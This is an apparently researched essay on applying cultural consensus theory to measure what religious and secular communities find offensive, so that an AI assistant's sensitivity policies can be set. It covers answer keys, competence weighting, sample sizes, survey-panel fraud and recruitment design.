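The two columns correlate perfectly, so factor analysis finds one pattern and the single-key model passes. If the groups are the same size, the model estimates the shared answers as 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, with a shifting bias of −1 for the secular informants and +1 for the devout informants.

Suppose the company's policy is to add context or soften the wording whenever an item scores 4 or more. That would affect two of the five items by secular standards and four by devout standards. By the shared key, it would affect three, which is one too many for the secular informants and one too few for the devout.

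The term "response bias" implies that the two-point gap is only a habit. Perhaps the devout informants do use 3 to mean what the secular ones mean by 1, or perhaps a joke about a dull sermon really bothers them more. The ratings would be the same in either case, so no analysis of these five items could tell which explanation is right.

The researchers could test whether devout and secular informants use the scale differently by adding some replies unrelated to religion, such as a rude answer about parking. If the devout informants also rated those replies two points higher, they would probably be using the scale differently, though they might take offence more readily at everything. If both groups rated them the same, the gap on the religious items would probably be real. The researchers could also ask how many people out of 10 would be insulted, or whether the assistant should have replied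 differently, because those answers depend less on what each informant means by a 4.

Anders and colleagues set the average shifting bias to zero within each group, but let each key have its own average level. With only one key, the model has to represent a gap between communities as a difference in bias, but with two it can represent the gap as a difference between the keys. Whether devout informants appear biased or appear to have a stricter norm may therefore depend on how many keys the researcher has assumed.

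In Gürkan and Suchow's study, differences in the overall level of people's answers may have been mistaken for differences in culture. They analysed 62 questions about AI from a 2021 online survey of 2,105 American adults and found four sets of shared answers, held by groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. The following table shows each group's estimated answers to some of the questions that divided the groups most, on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

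| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is losing personal interaction a concern? | .30 | .77 | .01 | .89 |
| Is smarter technology a likely benefit? | .11 | .55 | .03 | .93 |
| Is automating manufacturing jobs responsible? | .18 | .75 | .02 | .94 |
| Do you trust universities to set standards for AI? | .35 | .82 | .02 | .97 |

Group 3 is close to 0 on every line and group 4 is close to 1. Gürkan and Suchow report that group 3 was consistently more negative than the others across the survey and group 4 consistently more positive. People in these two groups may hold sweeping views about AI, but some may have chosen one end of the scale whatever the question, in which case the model has sorted people partly by how they fill in surveys. Groups 1 and 2 look more like communities with different opinions, although they also differ in level on every question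 shown.

Researchers should therefore never publish an answer key for offence alone. For each group and item, they should also give the average rating on the original scale and the share of informants at or above the policy line. They should give the average shifting bias for each declared religion, because a single-key model treats a difference in level between religions as a difference in bias. They should also report how large the groups were, how closely their keys correlated, and how well the models with one more and one fewer key fitted. Without those figures, readers can't tell a strong finding from a close decision like the one between two and three keys in the health study.

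### Groups that models find and groups that people declare

A company could group informants by declared religion and estimate an answer key for each group, or it could use a model to identify the groups and then check who is in them. The two approaches can give quite different results.

The senators' groups matched their declared parties almost perfectly, and also revealed a division within each party. In most other examples, the groups match known characteristics less closely. In the health study, fewer than half of one small group lived in the United States, while more than half of each other group did. Gürkan and Suchow found that age, gender and location did not explain who belonged to which group. Non-Christians, government workers and people earning over $100,000 tended only slightly towards a more negative view.

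To find a demographic explanation for their second factor, Gatewood and Cameron tested 14 characteristics, including age, education and income. Only place of residence was related to it, and that explained 15% of the variation. They then ran a cluster analysis on 29 people they had both interviewed and surveyed. It divided them into 12 who were cautiously ambivalent about tourism and 17 who were almost wholly positive. Gatewood and Cameron found no significant difference between the two clusters on any of the personal characteristics they checked, but the clusters differed on 47 of the 119 statements, such as whether tourism had made the islands "a land of strangers".

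Each cluster had a much higher eigenvalue ratio than the 29 people together, but this is weak evidence because the analysis had grouped people who answered alike. As a stronger test, Gatewood and Cameron compared each of the main survey's 277 respondents with the typical answers of both clusters and calculated which they resembled more. The results correlated at .90 with the respondents' positions on the second factor. The division in the small sample was therefore also the main division in the large one, though sorting people by age, income or education would have missed it. In the large sample, people with the positive view outnumbered those with the ambivalent view by about three to one.

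Religious communities probably face less pressure to agree than senators, who have party whips, but more than people giving opinions about tourism. If a church teaches clearly about blasphemy, its members might answer so similarly that a model can easily identify them as a group, while secular people might divide along lines that no survey has asked about.

Declared groups still have practical advantages. People recognise themselves in these groups and can object to how a study describes them. A company may know that a Catholic school runs an assistant or that a user is Muslim, but it cannot know that a user follows "key 2". Researchers also sometimes have good reason to expect a particular group to differ. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* set aside skilled birth attendants before testing whether the other 135 informants, lay women and traditional birth attendants,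 shared a key.

The best approach is to do both and compare them. The researchers would fit a multi-key model without using religion, then count how many members of each declared group followed each key. An invented result for 120 informants might be:

| Declared group | Follow key A | Follow key B |
|---|---|---|
| Practising Christians | 22 | 8 |
| Practising Muslims | 25 | 5 |
| Non-practising members of either faith | 7 | 23 |
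| No religion | 3 | 27 |

Here practice matters more than affiliation, so a single answer key for each declared faith would have mixed two norms. The researchers should also analyse each declared group separately, in case a small group has a key that the model missed. Counts like these make group membership look more certain than it is, so the researchers should also publish each informant's probability of following each key.

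*The Domestication of Machismo in Brazil* (2023), the largest direct comparison of religious and secular norms in the CCT literature, used declared groups. Researchers asked people in the city of Ribeirão Preto which traits were important for a man. The answers of 75 religious people about religious men had an eigenvalue ratio of 6.5 and an average competence of .64, and only one person's competence was below zero. They saw a good man as the head of the household, as in the secular model, but rejected that model's heavy drinking and promiscuity.

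The researchers found no differences between faiths. That is plausible for such general traits, but the sample could hardly have shown a difference for the smaller faiths. Of the 30 religious men, 13 were Protestant, eight were Catholic, five were Spiritist, two were Buddhist and two followed Afro-Brazilian religions. The last three groups each had fewer than the six members that a group needed in the simulations by Anders and colleagues.

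The Brazilian study also complicates the assumption that each informant follows one key. The secular model of masculinity came from asking people what Brazilian society in general expected, and the researchers note that religious men know that model as well as anyone. One religious man, who knew both sets of norms but lived by only one, said that other men would tell him he was "not being a man" if he talked about doing housework.

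Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, in *When there is more than one answer key*, treat this as a question to investigate. People draw on personal experience, informal learning and schooling, so a researcher should ask how much each person relies on each source. A woman who grew up in a strict Baptist family and now belongs to a humanist society could probably answer accurately for both communities. If the survey asked only what "most people" find offensive, a multi-key model would assign her to whichever community she had in mind. If it asked about each community in turn, the researchers could compare each set of her answers with that community's key.

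## What competence means when the subject is offence

A competence score of .3 might belong to a convert who is still learning what the other members of her mosque dislike. If the survey asked about personal reactions, it might also belong to a gay man who grew up in that mosque, knows exactly what its members dislike, and disagrees with much of it. The company should treat these two people differently, because the convert's answers are weak evidence about the mosque, while the man's are good evidence about whom a reply might hurt.

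### When there is something to know

People can be wrong about what most members of a community find offensive, as newcomers often are. The best evidence that agreement can indicate knowledge is Boster's study of manioc naming, which Romney and colleagues cite. Women agreed with one another more than men did, and women from the same family and residential groups gave especially similar answers, as they would if they had learned the names from each other. The people who agreed most with others were also the most consistent when retested, which Boster took as another sign of knowledge. People who don't know a plant's name have to guess and may guess differently next time.

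A retest can also help distinguish ignorance from dissent. In an invented example, Yusuf and Amina each have a competence of .3 on yes-or-no items, so each gives the community's answer 65% of the time. Yusuf knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest. If researchers repeat the items a month later, he should give the same answer to about 65% of them, because he knows 30% and will match his earlier guesses on about half of the rest. Amina gives the same answer to 95%, so she is not guessing. She seems to have settled views that differ from the community's on about a third of the items.

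The retest has to come late enough that people have forgotten their guesses. Even then, it can't identify someone who ticks "not offensive" every time, because their answers would be perfectly consistent.

### When there is nothing to be wrong about

On questions of personal offence, competence measures only how typical a person is, so weighting answers by it gives typical people more votes.

In an invented example, 18 men and 12 women from a church rate a reply that says women are unsuited to preaching. The men rate it 2 out of 7 and the women rate it 7. The women also differ from the men on other items, and there are fewer of them, so their average competence is .45 and the men's is .75. The plain average rating is 4.0, but the average weighted by competence is 3.4. If the company softens replies that score 4 or more, it would soften this one under the plain average but not under the weighted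 one, because the women's disagreement with the men has reduced their influence over a reply about women.

Reformers, converts and gay believers could lose influence in the same way. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, points out that every new belief starts with one person, and that some marginal beliefs later become conventions. He also quotes the anthropologist Roger Keesing's remark that shared values may "sustain the interests of some and work against the interests of others".

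Conformity could even explain results like Boster's. Aunger cites the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade's argument that people who follow their culture's standards without question will give the usual answer consistently and without hesitation. D'Andrade also noted that people who give typical answers tend to have other desirable qualities, such as intelligence, even on word-association tests, where no answer is right or wrong. So if the high-competence members of a congregation are consistent and intelligent, this doesn't show that their answers are correct. Consistency is more informative about people with low competence, such as Amina, because conformity cannot explain why they are consistent.

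Asking about the community's reaction removes much of the problem. Dissenters from a norm often know it very well because they have encountered it so many times. The gay man from the mosque can report that most members would dislike a reply, add that he doesn't mind it himself, and still get a high competence score.

A dissenter may also know something that the majority does not. Suppose most members of a parish privately dislike replies that call homosexuality a disorder, but nearly all of them believe that few others mind. A woman with a gay son has heard what many parishioners say in private, so she correctly answers that most would object. CCT would lower her estimated competence because it compares her answer with what the others believe, not with how they feel. As in other cases of pluralistic ignorance, only anonymous answers about parishioners' own feelings would reveal the mistake.

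Competence weights are therefore defensible for questions about the community, with that check, but personal answers should all count equally.

### Aunger's criticism and Romney's reply

Aunger mainly objects that consensus analysis idealises culture. It looks for one true description of a group, which may be a set of beliefs that no actual member holds, and treats members' departures from it as error. The word "competence" also implies a ranking, with an imaginary ideal informant at the top.

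Aunger tested whether the method at least gives stable results, using interviews about food avoidances with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He repeated the analysis many times with changes such as leaving out the youngest people, using different questions or coding the answers differently. The answer key changed significantly. Even random samples of different sizes from a single ethnic group produced keys that varied nearly as much as those from different ethnic groups.

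Individual competence scores also depended on who else was in the sample. Aunger accepts that this is sensible, since the score measures agreement with a group, but he objects that nothing in the analysis shows which group is the right one. A Reform Jew might score .8 among members of her own synagogue and .4 in a sample of all the Jews in her city, and a company would have to decide which score matters.

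Aunger also argues that people can agree without sharing a cultural norm. In some cultures, people classify foods as "hot" or "cold" according to a traditional theory of the body. When James Boster and Susan Weller asked Americans to classify foods this way, the Americans agreed with each other as much as members of a group that has such a theory, apparently by judging a food's spiciness or serving temperature. Similarly, an atheist might match a parish's answers just by noticing which replies are rude. Researchers could check for this by giving the parish's list to outsiders. If the outsiders agreed with the parish's key as closely as parishioners did, the list would mostly measure ordinary manners.

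Romney replied in 1999 that cultural consensus is a statistical model, so researchers can test whether it fits their data. This is a good answer to the charge that the method assumes a single shared culture. Romney and colleagues had already said in 1986 that the model does not apply when its assumptions fail, and that such a failure means the subject is not culturally defined, the informants do not share knowledge of it, or something else has gone wrong.

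The reply is less convincing about the Ituri results, because a model can fit two samples well and still produce a different answer key for each. Some variation between random samples is normal for any statistical estimate, and Aunger admits that he broke several unwritten rules of the method, such as using more than one coding scheme for the same answers. But testing the fit wouldn't help a company decide whether to study one synagogue or the whole city, or whether to include people who have stopped attending.

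Aunger would rather describe a group by the full range of its members' beliefs than by a single answer. A company can do both by reporting the distribution of personal answers beside the answer key.

### Disagreement about reclaimed slurs

A recent study of slurs shows how much members of one community can disagree. Some Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women have reclaimed words that others use to insult them, and now use those words among themselves with affection or pride. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of these communities to judge social-media posts containing the n-word, the f-word (here an anti-gay slur) or the b-word.

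The researchers recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three networks for people who work in AI. Fifty-four people completed a screening survey and 21 finished the task. Each of the 21 judged 100 posts containing one of the slurs, with six to nine people per slur. The researchers gave them no training, assuming that people from these networks already understood the importance of careful labelling.

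For each post, participants said what kind of reclaimed use it might contain, whether it was derogatory, whom the slur was aimed at, and in what context the author was using it. They also said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the group and then if the author did not. The table shows agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and .8 is high.

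| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | .05 | .07 | .18 |
| Is it derogatory? | .19 | .27 | .33 |
| Whom is it aimed at? | .19 | .16 | .24 |
| Report it, if the author is in the group? | .17 | .17 | .20 |
| Report it, if the author is not in the group? | −.06 | .24 | .25 |

These figures are very low, and counting all kinds of reclaimed use as the same answer made little difference. Chance and colleagues conclude that recruiting raters from the affected community is not enough to produce reliable labels.

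They also interviewed seven of the participants, whose histories help explain the disagreement. One trans person did not use the f-word because they thought it belonged to gay men who are not trans. Another participant had grown up in Nigeria, where other slurs were more common. The two people interviewed about the b-word said that older speakers use it mainly as an insult and younger ones are more likely to reclaim it. Both people interviewed about the n-word thought only Black people should use it.

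That last view is hard to reconcile with the −.06 in the table. The value may be near 0 because participants nearly always wanted to report the n-word when the author was not Black. Like a correlation, this measure of agreement can be close to 0 when almost every answer is yes.

Some of the disagreement was about what a post meant. One post said that women "want a lemonade moment so bad", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. In a few posts, the f-word meant cigarettes. Participants also saw no information about the author, and whom they imagined made a large difference. The researchers compared the share of participants who would report each post with its score from Perspective API, an automated tool that detects abusive text. For the n-word, the average gap was .14 when participants imagined an author who was not Black and .42 when they imagined a Black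 author. Researchers studying religious offence would likewise need to tell participants whether a Jewish joke is for a rabbi's speech or a stranger's.

The study is small, and its participants are unusually familiar with AI. More importantly, participants said what they themselves would want, rather than what most Black people or most women would want. People who disagree about whether to report a post might still agree about how their community would react, and the study can't show whether they do. It does show that people who share an identity may agree little in their personal judgements. A CCT study that found agreement this low should report that it found no answer key, and its competence scores would be close to meaningless.

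### Learning a norm or leaving

Long-standing members of a community may agree because they have learned its norm, or because the people who disagreed have left. Gürkan and Suchow ran into this problem in *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities*, a study of two Reddit groups where people post photographs of themselves and others rate their looks from 0 to 10. One group, r/truerateme, has its own definition of the scale, and its moderators warn people whose ratings are too high or too low. The other, r/rateme, puts more emphasis on personal impressions. The researchers collected 173,331 ratings by 16,718 users of r/truerateme. Judging beauty is quite different from judging offence, but few studies of norms have so much data.

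They extended CCT so that a user's competence could grow with experience. After *t* ratings, it is

*E*₀ + (*E*∞ − *E*₀)(1 − *e*^(−*Lt*)),

where *E*₀ is the user's starting competence, *E*∞ is a ceiling that is the same for everyone, and *L* is how quickly that user learns. Competence rises fastest at the beginning and levels off near the ceiling.

The model also uses the group's responses. It assumes that ratings further from the consensus get a smaller share of upvotes, and that moderators are more likely to give a warning when the error is larger. The moderators' estimated vigilance was .17, meaning they gave no warning for about five in six of even the largest errors.

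In r/truerateme, more experienced users gave ratings closer to the consensus, and newcomers whose ratings were already close to it tended to stay longer (a correlation of .38). In r/rateme, ratings did not converge however long people stayed. Gürkan and Suchow say it is unclear whether r/truerateme's users learned the norm or those with low competence were more likely to drop out.

Dropout alone can make a community seem to be learning. Suppose ten people join a church, five with a competence of .3 and five with .7, so the average is .5. If the five with .3 leave within a year, the average rises to .7, although nobody has learned anything. A survey of the remaining members would find strong agreement about what is offensive, but would miss those who left because the church's jokes about women or gay people offended them.

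Following the same newcomers for a year or two would show whether individuals change. The researchers could also survey people who recently left, as a separate group. Former members may know the norm well, and a company's model will talk to them too.

### Clergy and other spokespeople

A company that wants to know what offends Muslims or Catholics will probably start by asking an imam or a bishop, who are easy to find and have authority to speak. They are good sources on whether a reply misquotes scripture or breaks a religious rule, but they may be worse at judging how ordinary members would react. People watch their language around clergy, so a priest may not hear the jokes about confession that his parishioners tell each other.

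The nearest evidence comes from the Ituri Forest, where Aunger found that people whom their communities recognised as keepers of traditional knowledge did not have higher competence scores. Because the scores were unstable, this is only weak evidence that such people know less than their position suggests. Still, it is a reason not to assume that official experts know the shared answers best.

Gürkan and Suchow assume in their model that moderators know the consensus very accurately, though they acknowledge that real moderators can be biased or have low competence, and suggest estimating this in future work. A study that gave clergy extra weight from the start would have the same weakness.

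Romney and colleagues suggest using the theory to identify people with specialised knowledge, and mention research comparing healers with other people in a Mexican town. Researchers could also compare clergy with laity, asking separate questions about doctrine and about people's reactions. An imam, for example, would say whether a joke breaks a religious rule, then estimate how many of ten members would find it offensive. If he said nine but only three members anonymously called it offensive, the company could still rely on him for doctrine.

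Secular spokespeople raise a similar problem. An officer of a humanist association who spends much of the week on complaints about religious privilege might easily overestimate how many unbelievers mind hearing "I'll pray for you." Most people with no religion have never joined such an association, so its officers have little contact with them.

### Checks a study can run

Researchers can calculate each item's result with and without competence weights and publish both. The two results will probably be close for most items. Researchers should list any item whose results fall on different sides of the policy line, as they did for the reply about women preachers, and find out whose answers made the difference. If there are no such items, the plain average is simpler and easier to explain to the community.

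Researchers can also test whether the key depends on who took part, for example by drawing half the informants at random, estimating the key again, and repeating this a few hundred times. A reply that lands above the policy line in 98% of the draws is a much safer basis for a rule than one that does so in 55%. This test would show sampling variation, but not whether the study chose the right community.

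Retesting about ten items would help interpret low scores, as it did for Yusuf and Amina. The researchers should interview low scorers who give the same answers again, since they may be dissenters, have had a different group in mind, or have misunderstood the question the same way both times.

Low scores also need checking by subgroup, including sex, age, conversion and how often people attend services, even when overall consensus is high. In *Ethnography and Experiments*, Ross and Medin asked 130 Tzotzil Maya adults in Zinacantán, Mexico, to name all the trees they could. The eigenvalue ratio was 6.0 and everyone's competence was positive, so the sample easily passed the usual tests for consensus. But men agreed with each other more than with women, even after the researchers subtracted the agreement that the single-key model predicted.

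Ross and Medin then looked for the trees responsible for the difference. Women were more likely than men to name a few species that mattered for their own work, mostly as firewood. Of the 17 people who named the creek dogwood, 16 were women. A study of offence could also look for the specific replies on which groups differ, which a company would want to know. For example, men and women in a congregation might agree about jokes on scripture and differ only on four replies about marriage or modest dress.

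Some subgroups are hard to study safely. Gay members of a strict congregation may not want to identify themselves in a survey, and if the sample has only 30 people, publishing a separate result for gay members could reveal who they are. Researchers could combine data from several congregations before reporting such results, or recruit through an organisation for gay believers.

Weller, who developed the theory with Romney and Batchelder, has warned against removing people who do not fit. Removing them usually raises the eigenvalue ratio, so a divided community can look united only because the researchers removed the people who disagreed. The main analysis should include everyone except those who fail attention checks. If the researchers also report results without the low scorers, they should say how many people they left out and who those people were.

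## Choosing whom to ask and how many

A company that wants to know which jokes most of a city's Catholics would find offensive may need to ask only about 30 Catholics. If it also wants to know how many would be offended themselves, it needs to ask several hundred. Both questions can appear in the same questionnaire, so the company can easily end up with a sample large enough for only one of them.

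### Why a few informants can be enough

Romney and colleagues proposed samples of about half a dozen people at a time when a standard textbook on psychological testing recommended 300 to 1,000. They argued that so few could be enough because their model makes strict assumptions, members of a culture usually agree closely about the subject, and the researcher wants only one correct answer to each question. They calculated that nine informants with an average competence of .7 could determine the answers to at least 95% of yes-or-no items with 99% confidence. The number of informants needed rises to 14 at an average competence of .6 and to 23 at .5. They describe these numbers as a rough guide.

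For rating scales, researchers can use a standard formula from psychological testing. If *n* is the number of informants and *r* is the average correlation between them, the estimated answers should correlate with the true key at

√(*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

As the sample grows, informants' shared knowledge adds up, while their separate errors tend to cancel. Squaring an average competence of .5 gives an *r* of about .25. With 28 informants, the formula then gives √(7/7.75), or .95. Weller's table of sample sizes also lists 28 informants for this case, and ten when average competence is .7. The table below applies the formula to more cases.

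| Average competence | Informants for a correlation of .90 | For .95 | For .99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .3 | 44 | 94 | 498 |
| .5 | 13 | 28 | 148 |
| .6 | 8 | 17 | 88 |
| .7 | 5 | 10 | 52 |
| .8 | 3 | 6 | 28 |

Researchers won't know their informants' average competence until they run a pilot. Religious informants in the Brazilian study of masculinity averaged .64, but a study of offence should probably assume an average of .5 when planning.

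Even if estimates correlate at .95 with the true answers, they can be wrong about individual items. If the true answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, the estimates will typically miss by about half a point. An item estimated at 6 is safely above a policy threshold of 4, but one estimated at 4.2 could easily belong below it.

The top row of the table is also misleading. A competence of .3 means an average correlation of .09 between informants, far below the level at which Romney and colleagues think their assumptions hold. The most likely explanation is that the informants don't share an answer key, in which case asking 94 of them would not produce one.

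A high result from the formula doesn't prove that there is only one key, either. In the invented pool of 50 secular and 50 devout informants, the two communities' keys correlate at only .25, but the average correlation between informants is about .40, so the formula gives .99. That figure measures how well the sample estimates a blend of the two keys, and the blend correlates at only .79 with each community's own key.

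### Why counting offended people takes more

Informants who report a community norm are all describing the same thing, so each report is evidence about the whole community. A report of personal offence is evidence only about the person who gives it, so researchers who want to estimate the share of a community that is offended need a sample large enough to represent its members.

If about half of a random sample of 30 people find something offensive, the margin of error is 18 percentage points either way. It falls to 10 points with 100 people, 5 points with 385 and 3 points with 1,000. If 15 of 30 sampled parishioners dislike a joke, the true share of the parish could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The size of the community hardly matters unless it is small. A survey of a synagogue with 200 members would need about 132 of them, instead of 385 people, for a margin of 5 points.

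These margins assume that researchers choose people independently. If they recruit 385 Muslims through 20 mosques, and members of the same mosque tend to react alike, each extra person from a mosque adds less information. Even a slight correlation of .05 between reactions within a mosque would widen the margin from 5 points to about 7.

### A two-stage design

A sensitivity policy usually needs both figures, because a community may agree that a reply is offensive even when few of its members mind it. But asking hundreds of people about every item would be wasteful, so this invented design uses a small first stage to choose the items for a larger second one.

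| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the answer key | Estimate the share offended |
| People in each community | 40 | 385 |
| Total for four communities | 160 | 1,540 |
| Items | 30 | 12 |
| Main question | Would most people in your community find this offensive? | Does this offend you? |
| How to choose people | Varied members who know the community | A random sample |

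With 40 informants, ten can fail the attention checks and the remaining 30 will still be enough for a correlation of .95 at an average competence of .5. The 12 items in stage two could be the eight closest to the policy line and four clear cases. Stage two should also repeat the community question for a few items, in case the 40 informants were unusual.

Suppose two jokes about priests both score about 5 out of 7 in the Catholic answer key from stage one. In stage two, 31% of Catholics say the first joke offends them and 82% say the second does. The margins of error are about 5 and 4 points, so the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error, and it would not have shown up in the stage-one scores.

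Religion Unplugged's *4 Types Of Nones* reports that the political scientist Ryan Burge and his colleague Tony Jones surveyed 15,296 Americans through the company Qualtrics for about $110,000, or roughly $7 per person. At that price, stage two would cost about $11,000. A random sample of a small religious minority would cost far more, because most people contacted would not belong to it.

### Deciding who belongs

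The simplest way to define a religious community is by affiliation, but this includes many people who have little contact with other members. Only 13% of people in Britain who identify as Christian attend a service at least once a week, according to British Social Attitudes data in NatCen's *No revival in sight*. A random sample of 40 people who identify as Christian would therefore include about five weekly attenders. If a survey on offensiveness asked the sample what "most people in your parish" would find offensive, many of the other 35 would have to guess.

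Denomination is more specific, though the answer depends on how researchers ask. In *Does the CES accurately reflect America's religious landscape?*, Soler compares the Cooperative Election Study (CES), a large online survey, with a survey by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The CES offers "Protestant" as an answer without explanation, and 34.9% of people are counted as Protestant. Pew lists examples such as Baptist and Methodist, and its figure is 40%. Some people may not know that their church is Protestant. "Evangelical" is ambiguous too. In Pew's survey, 23% of Americans belong to evangelical denominations, but 29% call themselves born-again or evangelical, including some Catholics.

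Selecting people by the religion they were raised in gives another group. To measure how many people have changed religion, Pew Research Center (2025) asks adults for their current religion and the one in which they were raised. Half of South Koreans have left their childhood religion, compared with 5% of Poles, according to the National Catholic Reporter's account of the results. Selecting by upbringing or by current affiliation would therefore yield nearly the same people in Poland, while a South Korean study of people raised Christian could include many who now belong to no church.

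For most purposes, the best definition of a member remains someone who is affiliated with the community and has some contact with it, such as attending its gatherings several times a year or having close relatives who do. Researchers should still record denomination, attendance, upbringing and country separately, so that they can check afterwards which of these best explains differences in people's answers. The definition must also match the population the question is about. Someone recruited as a Catholic in Manchester can answer for a parish there, but probably not for Catholics in Manila.

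### People with no religion

Non-religious people are harder to define because the label only describes what they lack. Pew Research Center's *Many Religious 'Nones' Around the World Hold Spiritual Beliefs* (2025) covers 22 countries and counts atheists, agnostics and people whose religion is "nothing in particular" as non-religious. In nearly all of the countries, "nothing in particular" is the largest group. Belief in God among people with no religion ranges from 9% in Hungary to 45% in the United States and 92% in Brazil.

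Pew also counted people who reject God, an afterlife and anything spiritual beyond the natural world. They make up 28% of all adults in Sweden, about half of the country's non-religious people. In the United States, 29% of adults have no religion, but only 8% reject all three. A proportional sample of 40 non-religious Americans would therefore include about 11 such people.

Non-religious people also differ in their attitudes to religion, which may affect what offends them more than their beliefs do. When asked for important reasons why they are not religious, 47% of non-religious Americans cited dislike of religious organisations, 32% cited not believing in God or a higher power, and 30% cited bad experiences with religious people. Someone who left a church after being badly treated might find a cheerful invitation to church more hurtful than a lifelong atheist would.

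Two studies have used statistical clustering to sort non-religious people into types. In Britain, the Faraday Institute (2022) identified "campaigning" nones who are hostile to religion, "tolerant" ones who accept it, and "spiritual" ones. Burge and Jones divided 12,014 non-religious Americans into four types. Christianity Today's *The Nones, Dones, Zealous Nones, and the "Nones in Name Only"* describes one of them, the 21% who are "nones in name only". More than half of them say they pray daily.

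These types are useful reminders of whom to recruit, but researchers shouldn't treat them as communities. Burge and Jones chose four partly because people find it hard to remember a dozen, and neither study grouped people by what offends them. A better plan would be to recruit 40 people who are secular in the strict sense and 40 who have no religion but some spiritual beliefs, then use a multi-key model to test whether the two groups share a key.

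### Where to find informants

Each of the usual routes misses somebody.

| Route | Reaches well | Tends to miss | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel | People used to paid surveys | Some occasional worshippers; people who are rarely online | Pilots |
| Congregation | Regular worshippers | Lapsed members and people who have left | The answer key |
| Civil-society group | Activists and small subgroups, such as gay believers | People with no interest in joining | Filling gaps in the answer key |
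| Probability survey | A cross-section, including people indifferent to religion | Small communities and people who refuse to take part | Shares offended |

Most online panels are opt-in, meaning that people volunteer to take surveys, often for money. In the United States, these panels seem to overrepresent secular people somewhat. An older comparison, *The (Non) Religion of Mechanical Turk Workers*, found too few Catholics and evangelical Protestants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The difference is smaller in the 2024 CES, which also uses an opt-in panel. Soler found that 53.9% of its respondents seldom or never attend services, against 49% in Pew's random sample. People who attend a few times a year made up 12.9% of the CES and 18% of Pew's sample, but the shares attending weekly were almost equal. So a panel may include about the right number of devout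 people but too few who are loosely attached to a faith.

Nobody can say exactly how far off these panels are, because the US census does not ask about religion. In *Who Is Telling The Truth About American Religion?*, Burge lists five surveys whose estimates of the non-religious share of Americans in 2024 range from 22% to 34%. Researchers who weight their sample to match the population have to choose which of these estimates to use.

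In Britain, opt-in panels recently produced a worse error, in the opposite direction. In 2025 the Bible Society, a Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, a report based on surveys by the polling company YouGov. It put monthly churchgoing in England and Wales at 12%, up from 8% in 2018, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. But the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random samples, showed a fall from 12% to 9% in Britain over the same period, according to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* The Bible Society withdrew its report in March 2026 after YouGov found fraudulent responses. The two YouGov surveys had 19,101 and 13,146 respondents, according to CNN's Christopher Lamb, so large samples did not prevent the error. YouGov also collects the data for the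 CES, which suggests that a company's good record in one country does little to guarantee accurate results in another.

Bogus respondents are especially damaging in studies of small communities. Pew cites an opt-in survey in which 12% of young adults claimed to be licensed to pilot a nuclear submarine. If a panel of 10,000 people includes 100 practising Muslims and 200 people who say yes to anything that might qualify them for a paid survey, about two thirds of the "practising Muslims" in the resulting sample will be impostors. Researchers should therefore ask about religion among several other subjects, without revealing which answer qualifies. Saakyan and colleagues note that raters with more than one nationality may likewise report whichever earns them the highest wages.

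A company that buys a sample should also insist on seeing how the supplier checks it. The Bible Society had delayed its report for three months to examine the data, but The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed 'Quiet Revival' report* quotes the society complaining that it had no access to YouGov's systems for detecting ineligible respondents. David Voas, a social scientist who studies religion, however, told a briefing covered by Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026) that experts had been warning the society about bogus respondents for most of a year.

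Probability surveys, which choose people at random, largely avoid impostors but reach few members of small communities. In the 2025 British Social Attitudes survey, only 254 of the 4,468 people asked about their religion belonged to any non-Christian faith. At that rate, it would take nearly 6,800 respondents to find 385, who would still be a mixture of Muslims, Hindus, Sikhs, Jews and others. Existing panels of randomly chosen people make the search easier, because their members have often stated their religion already. Pew Research Center (2021) describes one with more than 13,500 American adults. A community that makes up 1% of the population would have about 135 members on that panel, enough for a margin of error of about 8 points.

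Random selection cannot reach everyone either. Pew conducted its large survey of American religion only in English and Spanish, according to its *Methodology* (2025), so the survey would miss an immigrant who speaks only Arabic or Punjabi. For stage one, researchers could reach such people through congregations or online advertisements in their languages. *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures* cites evidence that advertisements produce more varied samples than Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a similar service.

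### Keeping answers independent

Recruiting through a single congregation is the most common way to break CCT's assumption that people answer independently. Its members have heard the same sermons and argued about the same scandals, and may share a local norm that other congregations don't.

Suppose each church's key correlates at .8 with the key of the wider denomination, and each informant's ratings correlate at .8 with their church's key. Forty informants from one church would agree closely enough for the reliability formula to give .99, but their average ratings would correlate at only .79 with the denomination's key. Recruiting more people from that church would barely help. Interviewing four informants from each of ten churches would raise the correlation to .96 with the same number of interviews.

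Organised campaigns are a more serious threat, since people who learn that a survey will shape an AI model's behaviour have a reason to influence the results. In another invented example, 30 honest informants, each with a competence of .6, answer 40 yes-or-no items. Ten others follow a campaign's script, which matches the community's real answers on 34 items and reverses them on six. Because the campaigners always agree with each other, the single-key model estimates their competence at about .91 and that of the honest informants at about .56. The eigenvalue ratio is between 5 and 6 and every competence estimate is positive, so the sample passes the usual checks.

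On each of the six reversed items, about 24 honest informants give the community's answer, while about six honest informants and the ten campaigners give the opposite answer. A majority vote would get these items right, by about 24 to 16. The single-key model gets them wrong because it gives each campaigner's vote more than twice the weight of an honest informant's.

Researchers can make it harder for an organised campaign to skew the results by inviting people individually instead of circulating an open link, and by limiting how many come from any one organisation. They should also look for informants whose answers are nearly identical, and for items where the majority vote differs from the model's answer. But a campaign can be sincere. Norms often change because an advocacy group persuades many members of a community that a word is insulting, and the group's supporters should be included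 in the sample in proportion to their numbers.

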